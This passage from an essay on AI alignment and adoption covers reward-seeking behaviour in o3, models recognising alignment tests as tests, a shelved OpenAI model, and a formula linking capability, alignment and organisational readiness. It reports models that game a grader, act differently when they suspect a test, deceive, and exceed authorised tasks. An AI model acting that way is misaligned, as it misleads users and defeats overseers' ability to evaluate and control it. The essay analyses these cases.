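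The late version of o3 is a clearer case of misalignment than Codex was, under the definition that Chen and colleagues applied to Codex. It could evidently keep the promise, since it nearly always did under the other condition, and its reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. The failure also fits Wentworth's argument about koalas. A model trained on grades had learned to do what the grader rewards, which usually but not always matches what people want.

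The biggest change is in the remedy. When a base model writes another question instead of an answer, the user can see the failure and change the prompt. A reward-seeking model behaves well wherever the grading is good, so its ordinary answers may not reveal the problem. Prompts are also less reliable for investigating such a model. Højmark and colleagues put their claims about the grader into training documents partly because capable models can recognise such claims in a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between user and grader was a test and sided with the user.

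### Delayed releases and slow organisations

Alignment in this broader sense has held back at least one product. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI reported that the model's predecessor had caused fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model in a test of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, so alignment doesn't necessarily improve from one version to the next.

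Wentworth's argument predicts this kind of event, in which a company has a new model but can't use it because of how it behaves. But this was one decision by one company, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The fault also differed from the one Wentworth described, since nobody suggested that users couldn't explain what they wanted.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put the main limit somewhere else. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital or a court may need new rules, training and lines of responsibility before it can use even a capable and obedient model. In the earlier formula, this adds a third factor, the share of good answers that anyone is in a position to use:

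$$u = c \times a \times o$$

With invented values of 90% for c, 80% for a and 20% for o, only 14% of requests lead to anything useful. Perfect alignment would raise this to 18%, while doubling o would raise it to 29%.

There is some evidence that this factor matters. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Organisations being slow to change would explain this, but Hong and colleagues favour the explanation that benchmarks overstate what models can do. Epoch's own test helps to separate the two explanations because it graded the finished work directly, so a model could score well without any organisation having to change. The models still fell short, so the quality of their work was a limit at Epoch regardless of how quickly organisations change. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar pattern more widely, describing a "growing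 chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks.
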